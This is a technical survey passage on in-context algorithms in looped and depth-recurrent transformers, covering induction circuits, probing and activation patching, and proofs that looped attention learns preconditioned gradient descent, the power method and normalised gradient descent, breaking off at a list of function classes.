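# In-context algorithms in looped and depth-recurrent transformers

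## What in-context algorithms, loops and induction circuits are

A looped transformer is a neural network that applies one block of layers several times, with the same weights each time, before it produces an output. Most language models are ordinary (or untied) transformers, in which every layer has its own weights and runs once, so the number of layers fixes how much computation goes into each word. In a looped transformer, that amount can vary because the same small block can run four times or forty. A looped transformer trained on text is called a depth-recurrent language model. Its extra computation happens inside the network and produces no text, so researchers have to work out what the loops do from the network's internal numbers. They hope to find an in-context algorithm, a step-by-step procedure that a model runs on its prompt (the text it receives as input).

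### Attention, layers and the hidden state

A transformer cuts its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of hundreds or thousands of numbers. The vectors at all positions in the text make up the hidden state. In each layer, attention moves information between positions, and then a small feed-forward network, the MLP, transforms the vector at each position separately. Both stages add their results to the existing vectors. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe the running sum as a communication channel in which whatever one layer adds stays available to later layers unless one of them deletes it. After the last layer, an output layer converts the vector at each position into logits, which are scores for every token that could come next.

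Attention consists of several heads that run in parallel. For each position $i$ a head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector $v_i$. In the standard definition, which Yang, Watson and colleagues (2025), in *The Transformer Cookbook*, set out in full, the head then computes

$$\alpha_{ij} = \mathrm{softmax}_j\!\left(\frac{q_i \cdot k_j}{\sqrt{d}}\right), \qquad o_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij}\, v_j ,$$

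where $d$ is the length of the key vectors and the softmax turns raw scores into positive weights that sum to one. The condition $j \le i$ means that a position draws only on itself and on earlier text. Queries and keys settle where information comes from, and values settle what travels. The two can vary independently, and the induction circuit depends on this.

### Learning a rule and running a procedure

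In-context learning means using information in the prompt to do a task without any change to the model's weights. If a prompt lists three English words with their French translations and ends on a fourth English word, a capable model continues with the French translation. Accuracy on such "few-shot" prompts is one common measure of in-context learning. In *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) prefer a broader measure, which compares a model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token of a text with its loss at the 50th. This measure doesn't require researchers to choose tasks, but it combines every benefit of a longer context, including small ones such as predicting a surname better the second time it appears.

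The term in-context algorithm covers two things that are easily confused. One is learning a rule from examples in the prompt. For instance, in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) train a small transformer on prompts that pair items with labels and end by repeating one of the items, whose label the model must supply. If the examples are numerical, the rule might be a straight line, which attention layers can fit by gradient descent, a method of repeated small corrections.

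The model may instead run a procedure it already has on data it has never seen. *Inside the Loop* (Sesodia, Sock and colleagues, 2026) gives its models the links of a closed chain of 16 nodes in shuffled order, a starting node and a number of hops. The model must name the node where the walk ends. It learned to follow links in training, so only the particular chain is new.

Following links successfully does not show whether a model can learn an unfamiliar rule from examples. The two abilities also require different evidence. When a model follows a chain of links, there is a correct intermediate node after each hop, so researchers can look for that node inside the network. It is harder to tell how a model learns a rule, because quite different fitting methods can produce nearly the same prediction.

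### The induction circuit

The best understood mechanism of in-context learning is the induction circuit, a pair of attention heads in successive layers that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and copy what followed it. If a text has token A at position 10, token B at position 11, and A again at position 60, the circuit predicts B at position 61.

In the earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it. At position 11, it adds the identity of A to B's vector, which then encodes both the current token, B, and the preceding token, A. In the later layer, the induction head acts at position 60, where its query encodes the current token, A. Its keys encode what the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 11 also encodes A. Because the query and key match, the induction head places most of its attention weight on position 11 and copies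 B's identity to position 60, which raises the logit of B. Elhage and colleagues describe the trick as computing the key from tokens shifted one place back.

The rule holds for any A and B. Olsson and colleagues define induction heads by their behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where no statistics from training could help. In small models the mechanism is also visible in the weights. Muşat and colleagues trained a transformer with two attention layers, one head in each and no MLPs. They found that the first layer's weights link each position to the one before it, and the second layer's weights match the query item to whatever the first layer retrieved. They then simplified the model further and proved, under idealised assumptions about the data and the starting weights, that training changes only 19 quantities. Three of these grow large and together form an induction head.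 When the researchers removed the other 16, the three emerged at about the same times as before.

Why two layers? At the start, the vector at position 11 holds B and the vector at position 60 holds A, and the two have nothing in common for a query and key to match on. Some earlier step has to put A into B's vector. Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, turned this intuition into a theorem. Let $h$ be the number of heads, $m$ the length of the vectors, $p$ the bits of numerical precision and $n$ the length of the input. A one-layer transformer that solves the task on every input must satisfy

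$$h\,m\,p = \Omega(n),$$

that is, its size must grow at least in proportion to the input. For two layers, a constant number of heads, vectors of constant length and precision of order $\log n$ are enough.

The proof considers a string of $k$ hidden bits with one marker in front of one of the bits and a second marker at the end, so that the correct final output is the bit after the first marker. In a single layer, each head combines the bits' contributions into a weighted sum of fixed size. Because that sum is the same wherever the first marker stands, it must contain enough information to recover any of the $k$ bits, which takes at least $k$ bits of storage. The theorem applies only to perfect performance, so a one-layer model may still get some repetitions right.

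Olsson and colleagues tested the same point experimentally. They changed the architecture so that each head could mix the key at a position with the key at the previous position, which gives the model the shifted key without an earlier layer. With this change, one-layer models developed in-context learning, which they had shown little of before. The circuit therefore needs its first layer only to combine two neighbouring tokens, and any other mechanism that combines them can replace that layer.

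A single induction step is a very short procedure, but steps can be chained into longer ones. *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth* (2024) defines a "$k$-hop" task in which the result of each lookup is the starting point of the next. The string *baebcabebdea* ends in *a*. The most recent earlier *a* is followed by *b*, so the one-hop answer is *b*. The most recent *b* before that one is followed by *c*, so the two-hop answer is *c*.

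The circuit is harder to read off the weights of a large model, so researchers first search for heads that behave like induction heads. In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) generate 50 random tokens, repeat the sequence four times, and measure how strongly each head attends from each token to the tokens that directly followed the same token in earlier repeats. The average over five such sequences is the head's prefix-matching score. In Llama-3-8B, an open language model with 1,024 heads, about 3% of heads score 0.3 or more and a few reach 0.98. Crosbie and Shutova acknowledge that the score is a proxy, since it identifies heads with the right attention pattern but does not verify the circuit behind them.

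Crosbie and Shutova used ablation to test whether the heads matter. They replaced the output of the top-scoring 1% of heads with its average over ordinary text, then asked the model to classify four-letter strings as either alternating between two letters or random. With ten labelled examples in the prompt, the intact model scored 91.3%. Without those ten or so heads it scored 59.7%, where guessing gives 50%. Removing as many randomly chosen heads from the same layers left it at 85.9%, so the damage is specific to the heads that match prefixes. Keeping the heads but blocking their attention to tokens that had followed similar ones lowered accuracy to 65.3%, which ties most of the loss to the induction pattern. Since the letters differ from example to example, literal copying cannot explain the model's accuracy, and Crosbie and Shutova infer a looser kind of matching. These results are evidence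 that induction heads contribute to in-context learning, but not that they account for most of it in large models. Olsson and colleagues had causal evidence for that larger claim only in small models, and other heads (function-vector heads, which carry a compact code for the task) may also contribute.

### Loops and effective depth

A looped transformer swaps a tall stack of distinct layers for a short block that runs repeatedly. Write $h_t$ for the hidden state after $t$ loops, $f_\theta$ for the block with weights $\theta$, and $e$ for the embedded prompt. The simplest form is

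$$h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t + e) \quad \text{with input injection}, \qquad h_{t+1} = f_\theta(h_t) \quad \text{without it.}$$

Input injection feeds the original input back into the block at every loop. Without it, the prompt enters only once, as the starting state $h_0 = e$, and the hidden state must carry any information from the prompt that later loops need. Sesodia and colleagues don't use input injection, but they add a learned vector at each loop to mark its number. Many looped language models have unshared layers before the block, called the prelude, and after it, called the coda. The hidden state has reached a fixed point if another loop leaves it unchanged.

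Effective depth is the number of layer applications in one pass through the network, counting repeated layers each time. A block of $L$ layers that runs $T$ times has effective depth $L \times T$, plus the layers in any prelude and coda. Sesodia and colleagues compare a four-layer block looped eight times with an untied transformer of 32 layers. Both apply 32 layers to every input, so they use the same amount of computation, but the untied model has about eight times as many parameters (25.72 million, compared with 3.22 million for the looped model).

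The untied stack could, in essence, reproduce the loop by giving its eight groups of four layers identical weights, but the loop cannot reproduce every 32-layer stack. Since the untied model can express at least as much, any advantage a looped model has on a task must come from the weights that training produces.

Looping could also let a single layer perform induction, which otherwise requires two. The shared layer could contain both a previous-token head and an induction head. The previous-token head would mark B's vector on the first loop, and the induction head could match against that mark on the second. Whether trained models learn this arrangement is an empirical question.

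A model's loop budget is the number of loops it gets, in training or in use. A fixed budget is the same for every input. A variable budget can change from one use to the next, either because the user sets it or because a stopping rule ends the computation. Zhu, Peng and colleagues (2025) list several stopping rules in *A Survey on Latent Reasoning*. One stops when the sum of halting probabilities crosses a threshold, and another stops when the hidden state changes by less than a set amount. They see a drift towards simpler rules and suggest that elaborate ones may not help enough to justify their complexity, though they infer this from designers' choices and not from a direct comparison.

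Looping in transformers dates from 2019, when Dehghani and colleagues introduced the Universal Transformer, which repeats a layer with shared weights and computes separately for each position when to stop. That year, Bai and colleagues proposed deep equilibrium models, which treat the fixed point of a repeated layer as the output and solve for it directly. According to Sesodia and colleagues, looping then received little attention until 2025, when models with billions of parameters, including Huginn-3.5B, performed well enough to revive interest. Coconut and CoTFormer, two related designs in the survey by Zhu and colleagues, feed hidden states back as extra token positions, which both lengthens the sequence and deepens the computation.

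### Probes, the logit lens and patching

Most of the evidence about what happens between the first loop and the last comes from three tools. A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to read a chosen quantity from a hidden state, such as the node that a walk has reached after three hops. If the probe succeeds on new prompts, the hidden state contains that information in an accessible form. Some of that success may come from the classifier's flexibility, so Sesodia and colleagues subtract the accuracy of a second probe trained on shuffled labels. They call the difference selectivity and count a node as decodable once its selectivity reaches 0.5.

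Even a highly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe decodes. For this reason, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, classify probing as correlational evidence, which needs support from an intervention before it counts as an account of mechanism. A failed probe is also hard to interpret, since the hidden state may contain the information in a form that no linear classifier can extract.

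The logit lens applies the model's own output layer to an intermediate hidden state. In a looped model, this means stopping after $t$ loops and reading the answer. The method doesn't train a classifier, so it avoids the concern that a flexible classifier could learn the task itself. At the last loop, it reproduces the model's actual answer. However, the output layer is suited to final states, so an intermediate result in another format can look like noise. A token that does appear may also not affect later computation.

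In activation patching, researchers run the model on two prompts, replace part of the hidden state in one run with the corresponding part from the other, and let the computation finish. Sesodia and colleagues use pairs of prompts with the same chain of links but different starting nodes. After a chosen loop, they swap the state at the position that produces the answer and check whether the remaining loops lead to the node that the other prompt's walk would have reached. A changed answer shows that the model uses something in the patched vector, but not which of the vector's contents caused the change or how earlier loops computed them. An unchanged answer is ambiguous, because other parts of the network can carry the same information or compensate for the change. Barez and colleagues also point out that a causal pathway established by patching may be one of several that jointly produce the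 behaviour.

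## Gradient descent in looped linear attention: what has been proved

Showing that a transformer can carry out an algorithm is much easier than showing that it learns to, which requires a proof that training arrives at suitable weights. For the easier claim, a researcher can choose the weights by hand and check that the network computes the right steps. Most early theory of in-context learning took this approach. In 2022, von Oswald and colleagues and, separately, Akyürek and colleagues built attention layers that each perform one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt. Giannou and colleagues (2023), in *Looped Transformers as Programmable Computers*, found weights with which a looped transformer runs programs made of a single kind of instruction, so that enough loops can carry out a computation of any length. This result does not establish which algorithm a trained looped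 transformer runs.

In 2023, Ahn and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues proved that the best weights for one layer of simplified attention perform one step of gradient descent. For several layers, Ahn and colleagues proved only that weights implementing gradient descent are one of the points where training might stop. Looping makes the multi-layer case easier to analyse because every step uses the same weights. *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?* (Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues, 2024) uses this to prove what the best looped model computes and, under tighter restrictions, that training reaches that model.

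### One loop as one step of gradient descent

The task is in-context linear regression. Each prompt holds $n$ examples, and example $i$ pairs a vector $x_i$ of $d$ numbers with a label $y_i = w_*^\top x_i$. The coefficients $w_*$ are hidden and change from prompt to prompt, and the labels contain no noise. After the examples comes a query $x_q$, whose label the model must predict. Gatmiry and colleagues write the prompt as a matrix with one column for each example and a last column for the query:

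$$Z_0=\begin{bmatrix} x_1 & \cdots & x_n & x_q\\ y_1&\cdots&y_n&0\end{bmatrix}.$$

Their model uses linear attention, which drops the softmax and takes the raw products of queries and keys as attention weights. One loop computes

$$Z_{t+1} = Z_t - \frac1n\,P Z_t M\,(Z_t^\top Q Z_t),\qquad Q=\begin{bmatrix}A&0\\0&0\end{bmatrix},\quad P=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\0&1\end{bmatrix}.$$

$Q$ merges the query and key weights, $P$ holds the value weights, and the mask $M$ stops any column from drawing on the query column. The zeros in $Q$ mean that columns are compared only through their $x$ parts, by way of a $d \times d$ matrix $A$. The zeros in $P$ mean that only the bottom row of $Z$ ever changes. If $r_j$ is the bottom entry of column $j$, the whole loop comes down to

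$$r_j \leftarrow r_j - \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n r_i\, x_i^\top A\, x_j .$$

The bottom row starts as the labels $y_i$. The loop then changes it exactly as gradient descent on the squared error $\frac{1}{2n}\sum_i (w^\top x_i - y_i)^2$ changes the residuals $r_i = y_i - w^\top x_i$, if $w$ starts at zero and each step adds $A\,\frac1n \sum_i r_i x_i$ to it. We take the matrix $A$ to be symmetric for now. The query's entry starts at zero and follows the same formula, so it equals $-w^\top x_q$, the negative of the prediction.

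The matrix $A$ is the preconditioner, which sets how far each step goes in each direction, and the whole procedure is preconditioned gradient descent. The coefficients $w$ never appear in the hidden state. *Context Collapse* (Ott, 2025), a master's thesis from the Technical University of Munich, describes the loop as updating the labels and leaving the parameters implicit. Anyone looking for the model's current estimate of $w$ would have to infer it from what remains of the labels.

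Since $y_i = w_*^\top x_i$, the sum $\frac1n\sum_i r_i x_i$ equals $S(w_* - w_t)$, where

$$S = \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n x_i x_i^\top$$

is the prompt's own covariance, a matrix that records how widely its $x$ values spread in each direction. Substituting this into the gradient step gives a simple rule for the error:

$$w_* - w_{t+1} = (I - AS)(w_* - w_t), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_* - w_L = (I-AS)^L\, w_* .$$

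Each loop multiplies the remaining error by the same factor, $I - AS$.

A small example with $x = 1, 2, 3$ and $y = 2x$ shows the effect of that factor. Here $S = (1+4+9)/3 = 14/3$, and the slope to recover is 2. With $A = 0.15$, the product $AS$ is 0.7, so each loop leaves 30% of the error. Over three loops, the implied slope rises from 0 to 1.4, 1.82 and 1.946. The bottom row falls from 2, 4, 6 to 0.6, 1.2, 1.8 after the first loop. For a query of $x_q = 4$, the predictions after each loop are 5.6, 7.28 and 7.784, approaching the correct value of 8.

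With $A = 0.45$, the product is 2.1 and the factor is $-1.1$. The slope jumps to 4.2, drops to $-0.42$, and swings more widely with every further loop. $A = 0.15$ works for the first prompt but can fail on others. If another prompt doubles the inputs to 2, 4 and 6, $S$ becomes four times as large, $AS$ rises to 2.8, and the error grows by 80% in magnitude per loop. Extra loops therefore help only when $AS$ lies strictly between 0 and 2 in one dimension, or when every eigenvalue of $AS$ does in higher dimensions (the eigenvalues are the factors by which the matrix stretches its own characteristic directions).

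Setting $A = S^{-1}$ would remove the whole error in one loop. A trained model can't do this for each prompt, because $A$ is part of its weights and $S$ differs between prompts.

### What training finds

Gatmiry and colleagues draw the vectors $x_i$ from a Gaussian distribution with covariance $\Sigma$, and the coefficients $w_*$ from a Gaussian with covariance $\Sigma^{-1}$. The quantity to minimise is the average squared error over all possible prompts, which amounts to having unlimited training data. They keep the forms of $Q$ and $P$ above, except that the bottom row of $P$ may also contain a vector $u$. Their first theorem concerns the global minimiser, the weights with the lowest possible loss for a given number of loops $L$. If $8Ld^2/\sqrt n \le 2^{-2L}$, then $u = 0$ and

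$$(1-c)\,\Sigma^{-1} \preceq A \preceq (1+c)\,\Sigma^{-1}, \qquad c = 8\left(\frac{8Ld^2}{\sqrt n}\right)^{1/(2L)},$$

where $\preceq$ means that the inequality holds in every direction. With $u = 0$, the model performs exactly $L$ steps of preconditioned gradient descent, and as prompts get longer its preconditioner approaches the inverse of the covariance from which all the prompts come. This makes sense, since the covariance $S$ of a long prompt is close to $\Sigma$, so $\Sigma^{-1}$ is nearly right for all of them.

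For shorter prompts the best step is more cautious. Ott derives the exact answer for a single loop and $\Sigma = I$, recovering a result of Ahn and colleagues:

$$A = \frac{n}{n+d+1}\,I .$$

With two dimensions and ten examples, that is about 0.77 of the full step. The step is smaller because prompts vary, and a full step overshoots whenever a prompt's spread is large.

The theorem for $L$ loops constrains $A$ tightly only when the prompt is very long. The following figures are calculated from the theorem's formula and don't appear in the paper. For two loops and two dimensions, the theorem requires $n \ge 2^{20}$, about a million examples. At that length $c$ is 4, so the lower bound on $A$ is negative and doesn't guarantee that the model steps in the right direction. The value of $c$ falls below 1 only above $2^{36}$ examples, roughly $7 \times 10^{10}$, and placing $A$ within 10% of $\Sigma^{-1}$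 takes about $7 \times 10^{18}$. The accompanying bound on the loss, $8Ld^2 2^{2L}/\sqrt n$, is informative for shorter prompts. At a million examples it guarantees a loss of at most 1, while a model that always answered zero would have a loss of 2.

Small experiments suggest that the conclusion holds and that the bound is loose. Gatmiry and colleagues trained looped models on five-dimensional inputs with $\Sigma = I$ and varied the number of examples. Whenever there was more than one example, $A$ ended up very close to the identity matrix, even with fewer examples than dimensions. They leave a proof for short prompts open. In separate ten-dimensional runs, $A$ failed to approach the identity only in the model trained with a single loop. This is consistent with the one-loop formula, in which $A$ is close to the identity only when $n$ is much larger than $d$.

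Ott solved the case of two loops and two dimensions exactly. With up to 14 examples, the best $A$ is a multiple of the identity, but from 15 on it also contains a rotation, so each step points somewhat to the side of the gradient. Gatmiry and colleagues' formula for the loss contains the square root of $A$, which in effect restricts $A$ to symmetric matrices and so excludes rotations. The two results agree in the limit, because Ott's solution also tends to $\Sigma^{-1}$ as $n$ grows. At realistic prompt lengths, though, "gradient descent with roughly the inverse covariance" may not describe the best looped model exactly. The rotation could also come from the constraint on the weights, since it disappeared in Ott's preliminary checks once he lifted that constraint.

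### Whether training gets there

Knowing the best weights leaves open whether training finds them. The loss is a polynomial of degree $2L$ in the entries of $A$, and its surface is not a simple bowl, so training could in principle stall far from the optimum. For this part Gatmiry and colleagues restrict the setting further, to $\Sigma = I$ and $u = 0$, and study gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps on the exact average loss. They show that as long as the loss $\mathcal L$ is above $16Ld\,4^L/\sqrt n$,

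$$\|\nabla_A \mathcal L\|^2 \;\ge\; \tfrac{1}{16}\,\mathcal L^{(2L-1)/L}.$$

The gradient therefore can't vanish while the loss is above that floor, so training can't get stuck at a higher loss. Under gradient flow, the loss falls at a rate equal to the squared norm of the gradient, so the inequality also implies that the time needed to reach a loss of $\xi$ grows like $\xi^{-(L-1)/L}$. With many loops, each successive halving of the loss takes nearly twice as long as the one before. Models with more loops also converged more slowly in the experiments.

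The restriction on the weights matters most for the claim that the model learns an algorithm. With $Q$ and $P$ in the prescribed form and $u = 0$, the loop performs preconditioned gradient descent for every possible $A$, even a useless one, so training only chooses the preconditioner. The theorems establish which version of gradient descent the model ends up with, under the assumption that it will be some version.

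The experiments add some evidence that the loop is useful as a procedure. Models that Gatmiry and colleagues trained with two or five loops kept improving when run for many more, both on prompts like those in training and on prompts whose covariance was no longer the identity. A related theorem guarantees small errors on unfamiliar prompts if their covariance lies between zero and twice the training covariance, with some margin at both ends, and if there are enough loops and the training prompts are long enough. The error rule suggests the same limits. If $A = \Sigma^{-1}$ and a prompt has exactly twice the training covariance, each loop multiplies the error by $-1$, so the error changes sign but never shrinks.

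### When prompts differ widely

Prompts drawn from a Gaussian with a fixed covariance are an easy case. In a follow-up, *On the Role of Depth and Looping for In-Context Learning*, Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024) let the eigenvalues of the prompt's covariance range from 1 to some larger number $\kappa$, and asked how many layers a model needs to handle every prompt in that range.

Suppose, to keep things simple, that layer $t$ has a preconditioner $a_t I$. In a direction where the prompt's covariance is $\lambda$, the layer multiplies the error by $1 - a_t\lambda$, and $L$ layers multiply it by

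$$p(\lambda) = (1-a_1\lambda)(1-a_2\lambda)\cdots(1-a_L\lambda).$$

This polynomial equals 1 at $\lambda = 0$ and must be close to 0 everywhere between 1 and $\kappa$ for the model's predictions to be accurate. Gatmiry and colleagues prove that a model with fewer than about $\sqrt\kappa$ layers, whatever its weights, will be wrong by at least half the true value on some prompt in the range. An untied transformer can match this limit, up to a factor that depends on the accuracy required, by spacing its $a_t$ according to the Chebyshev polynomials, which stay small over a whole interval. A looped model has to use the same $a$ in every loop, so the gradient-descent construction needs a number of loops proportional to $\kappa$. If $\kappa$ is 100, that is on the order of 100 loops compared with 10 untied layers, so sharing weights within this family of constructions requires much more computation.

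All of these results assume the constrained form of $Q$ and $P$. For unrestricted weights, the lower limit drops to the order of $\log \kappa$, and a looped model can reach it. Fu and colleagues (2023) construct a model with eight extra attention layers and a loop that performs Newton's method, improving an estimate of the inverse covariance on each pass. The model computes the preconditioner from its prompt, which removes the difficulty of a fixed $A$. The weights are again chosen by hand, and Gatmiry and colleagues don't show that training a looped model leads to this construction.

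Weight sharing has a compensating benefit on prompts unlike those in training. Suppose half the training prompts have $\lambda = 1$ in every direction and the other half have $\lambda = 8$. An untied model with two layers can set $a_1 = 1$ and $a_2 = 1/8$ and make no errors in training. On a prompt with $\lambda = 4$, however, it multiplies the error by $(1-4)(1-\tfrac12) = -1.5$, so its coefficients are further from the truth than zero would be. A looped model with two loops does best in training with $a = 3/17$. It leaves 68% of the error at $\lambda = 1$ and 17% at $\lambda = 8$, so it does much worse than the untied model in training, but it leaves only 9% at $\lambda = 4$ and shrinks the error at every value between 1 and 8.

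Gatmiry and colleagues prove a general version of this contrast. When $\kappa$ is at least 10, there are training distributions for which an untied model can be perfect on the training distribution but fail on slightly different prompts, with a loss that grows at least as fast as $9^{L-1}$. The best looped model stays accurate across nearly the whole range if training includes enough prompts with a large spread in every direction. Large spreads force $A$ to be small, and a step that is safe for the largest spread is safe for all smaller ones. The result for untied models shows that a fragile optimum exists for some training distributions, but not that training usually ends there.

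The experiments nonetheless support the same conclusion. They used ten-dimensional inputs, 20 examples per prompt and covariances of the form $sI$. Models were trained on 2, 5 or 9 values of $s$ spaced evenly from 1 to 8 and tested on values up to 0.5 away from those. Looped models performed better in all three settings, with the largest advantage when there were only two training values. When the values of $s$ instead filled the whole range evenly, a looped model with $L$ loops came close to an untied one with $L$ layers, even at $\kappa = 8$. The loop's theoretical disadvantage is barely visible at such a small $\kappa$. Every covariance was also a multiple of the identity, so no prompt had wide spread in one direction and narrow spread in another, the case in which a single step size should work least well.

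Gatmiry and colleagues also prove two results about when such a model should stop. First, the bottom row of the matrix shrinks as the fit improves, and once its length falls below a threshold, the prediction is within a chosen distance of the true label. The model could therefore stop early on an easy prompt without knowing the answer. Second, if the loss changes monotonically with depth for every possible covariance, all the layers must have the same preconditioner, and a looped model's loss eventually becomes monotonic. They take this as a sign that looped models suit early stopping, but a monotonic loss can also rise. With $A = 0.45$ in the example above, the error grew with every loop.

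### Principal components and the power method

The models discussed so far omit layer normalisation, which rescales the vector at each position to a standard length and is used in nearly every practical transformer. *Looped Transformers with Layer Normalization Provably Learn the Power Method* (Wu, Zhang and Cao, 2026) includes it and studies a different task. The prompts contain unlabelled data vectors, and the model has to find their leading principal component, the direction in which the data vary most.

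The classical power method finds the top eigenvector of $XX^\top$, where the columns of $X$ are the data vectors. It starts from a random vector $a$, multiplies it by $XX^\top$, rescales the result to length 1, and repeats. If the two largest eigenvalues are 3 and 1, each repetition triples the size of the component along the top eigenvector relative to the component along the second. If these components start equal, the second is 1/27 the size of the first after three repetitions.

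In the looped model, the input contains the data vectors and, in a last column, the random vector $a$, stored in separate rows. One loop computes

$$E \leftarrow \mathrm{LN}\!\left(E + V E E^\top W E\right),\qquad E_0=\begin{bmatrix} X & 0\\ 0& a\end{bmatrix},$$

where $\mathrm{LN}$ rescales every column to length 1, $W$ merges the query and key weights, and $V$ holds the value weights. The training loss measures only how far the final output lies from the leading component. (If several directions tie for the largest spread, any combination of them counts.) It contains no reference to the power method or to any intermediate step.

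Wu and colleagues prove that gradient descent keeps the weights in the form

$$W=\begin{bmatrix}0& w I\\ 0&0\end{bmatrix},\qquad V=\begin{bmatrix}0&0\\ vI&0\end{bmatrix}$$

at every training step. With these weights, the data columns stay as they are, and each loop changes the last column to

$$a_{\ell+1} = \frac{(I+\rho XX^\top)\,a_\ell}{\|(I+\rho XX^\top)\,a_\ell\|},\qquad \rho = wv .$$

The $I$ comes from the residual connection, which adds a layer's output to its input. During training, $w$ and $v$ each grow in proportion to the fourth root of the number of training steps, so $\rho$ grows in proportion to the square root, and the $I$ matters less and less. In the limit, each loop is exactly one step of the power method. The loss doesn't go to zero, because $L$ steps of the power method only approximate the answer. The gap between the loss and its limit shrinks in inverse proportion to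 the square root of the number of training steps, so halving it takes four times as much training.

The theorem requires at least three dimensions, a small learning rate, data vectors of length 1, a distribution unchanged by rotation, and few prompts whose data vectors nearly lie in a lower-dimensional subspace. It also assumes training on the exact average loss, starting from $W = 0$ and the identity matrix in the lower left block of $V$. In experiments with a finite data set, 16 dimensions, 32 data vectors and ten loops, ordinary stochastic training from the same starting point produced the predicted pattern of weights, and their growth matched the fourth-root law.

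Wu and colleagues read the result as an "algorithmic implicit bias", meaning that of the many procedures that could find principal components, gradient descent selects the power method. Their theorem goes further than the one on regression in that all the entries of $W$ and $V$ are free to change. But the weights start in the special form, and the symmetry of the data keeps them there throughout training. Within that form, the model can only compute $(I + \rho XX^\top)^L a$, suitably rescaled, and only $\rho$ is left to learn. The theorem doesn't address whether a model that starts from random weights would also arrive at the power method.

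Normalisation is essential to the exact result. Wu and colleagues tested this on an easier task, training a single layer without normalisation to imitate one step of the power method, with the correct output as its target. The layer outputs $(I + \gamma XX^\top)a$, which still contains the old vector $a$. A larger $\gamma$ would reduce the relative contribution of $a$, but it would also make the output longer than the target. Training therefore settles on a finite $\gamma$ that balances the two, and some error always remains, whether or not the target has length 1. With normalisation, length no longer matters, so $\gamma$ can grow without limit and the error can get arbitrarily close to zero.

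The unnormalised layer isn't useless when it runs in a loop. Each loop shrinks the rival component relative to the wanted one by

$$\frac{1+\gamma\lambda_2}{1+\gamma\lambda_1}\qquad\text{instead of}\qquad \frac{\lambda_2}{\lambda_1},$$

where $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are the two largest distinct eigenvalues. With eigenvalues of 3 and 1 and $\gamma = 1$, say, the ratio is 1/2 and not 1/3, so three loops leave 1/8 of the rival component where the power method leaves 1/27. The layer finds the same direction more slowly, and no amount of further training speeds it up. These guarantees cover any new data vectors of length 1, whatever their distribution, as long as the starting vector has some component in the right direction.

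### Classification with softmax attention

Linear attention is the other large simplification in these proofs. Zhang and Cao (2026) do without it in *Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent*, where the examples carry labels of $+1$ or $-1$ and the model must output a vector $\theta$ that separates the two classes. They combine each example with its label into $z_i = y_i x_i$, so that $\theta^\top z_i$ is positive when $\theta$ classifies example $i$ correctly. The loss on the prompt is

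$$\mathcal L(\theta)=\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n e^{-\theta^\top z_i},$$

an exponential loss that theorists often group with logistic regression because it behaves similarly on well-classified examples.

The construction makes neat use of the softmax. The last column of the input holds the current $\theta$, and its attention weight on example $i$ is proportional to $e^{-\theta^\top z_i}$. If three examples have values of $\theta^\top z_i$ of 2, 0 and $-1$, they receive about 3.5%, 26% and 70.5% of the attention, so the misclassified example counts most. The layer then adds a multiple $\alpha$ of the weighted average of the $z_i$ to $\theta$. The sum by which the softmax divides is $n$ times the loss, and the weighted average is therefore exactly $-\nabla\mathcal L/\mathcal L$:

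$$\theta_{\ell+1}=\theta_\ell-\alpha\,\frac{\nabla \mathcal L(\theta_\ell)}{\mathcal L(\theta_\ell)} .$$

Plain gradient descent becomes very slow on separable data because the gradient vanishes along with the loss. Normalised gradient descent divides the gradient by the loss, which keeps the steps from vanishing, and the parameter vector $\theta$ turns towards the direction that separates the classes with the widest margin. One attention head per layer is enough to match this algorithm exactly for any set of examples.

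Zhang and Cao train a single layer to imitate one step of plain gradient descent, starting from zero weights, with Gaussian inputs and a number of examples at least of the order of $d^2$. The layer converges to the normalised version instead, which they take as a sign that transformers may discover mechanisms different from those of their teacher. But the architecture leaves little alternative. The layer can't reproduce the plain gradient because softmax weights always sum to one, and Zhang and Cao note that no setting brings the training error to zero. The layer learns the closest match to its teacher that a softmax allows. Its step size is close to $\alpha e^{\sigma^2/2}$, where $\alpha$ is now the teacher's step size and $\sigma^2$ the variance of the inputs. In high dimensions $e^{\sigma^2/2}$ is about the typical loss at the random starting vector, so multiplying by it undoes the division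 by the loss on average.

Only after this training do Zhang and Cao run the layer in a loop. The proof therefore doesn't show that a softmax model would learn the same procedure if it trained with its loops in place, as the linear models of Gatmiry and of Wu did. (Researchers have trained full softmax looped transformers on regression in that way, but the support there is experimental.) The theorem does say how good the looped model's answer is. For a broad class of input distributions, the distance between the direction of $\theta_L$ and the true one is, with high probability, at most of the order of

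$$\frac{\log n}{\alpha L}+\frac{d\log \rho}{n},$$

where $\rho$ here stands for the largest of several quantities, including $n$ and $d$, and matters only through its logarithm. More loops shrink the first term and leave the second alone. Past a certain number of loops, only more examples in the prompt can improve this guarantee.

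## Looped transformers trained to fit data from examples in the prompt

The proofs about gradient descent and the power method rely on simplified attention or specially chosen starting weights. In an earlier experiment that used neither, Yang, Lee and colleagues trained a one-layer version of GPT-2, with softmax attention, an MLP and layer normalisation, in a loop from random weights (*Looped Transformers are Better at Learning Learning Algorithms*, 2023; ICLR 2024). Their largest model has under ten million parameters, and looped models have since grown to billions. Papers from 2026 still cite the work for what its loops learned and where they failed.

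### Four kinds of function

The tasks come from Garg and colleagues, who showed in 2022 that an ordinary transformer can learn to fit whole classes of functions from examples. For every prompt, a program draws a new function $f$ at random, along with input vectors of 20 numbers from a standard Gaussian distribution. The prompt then reads $x_1, f(x_1), x_2, f(x_2), \dots$ and ends with an input whose value the model must predict. Yang and colleagues used four classes:

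- linear functions with 20 random coefficients;
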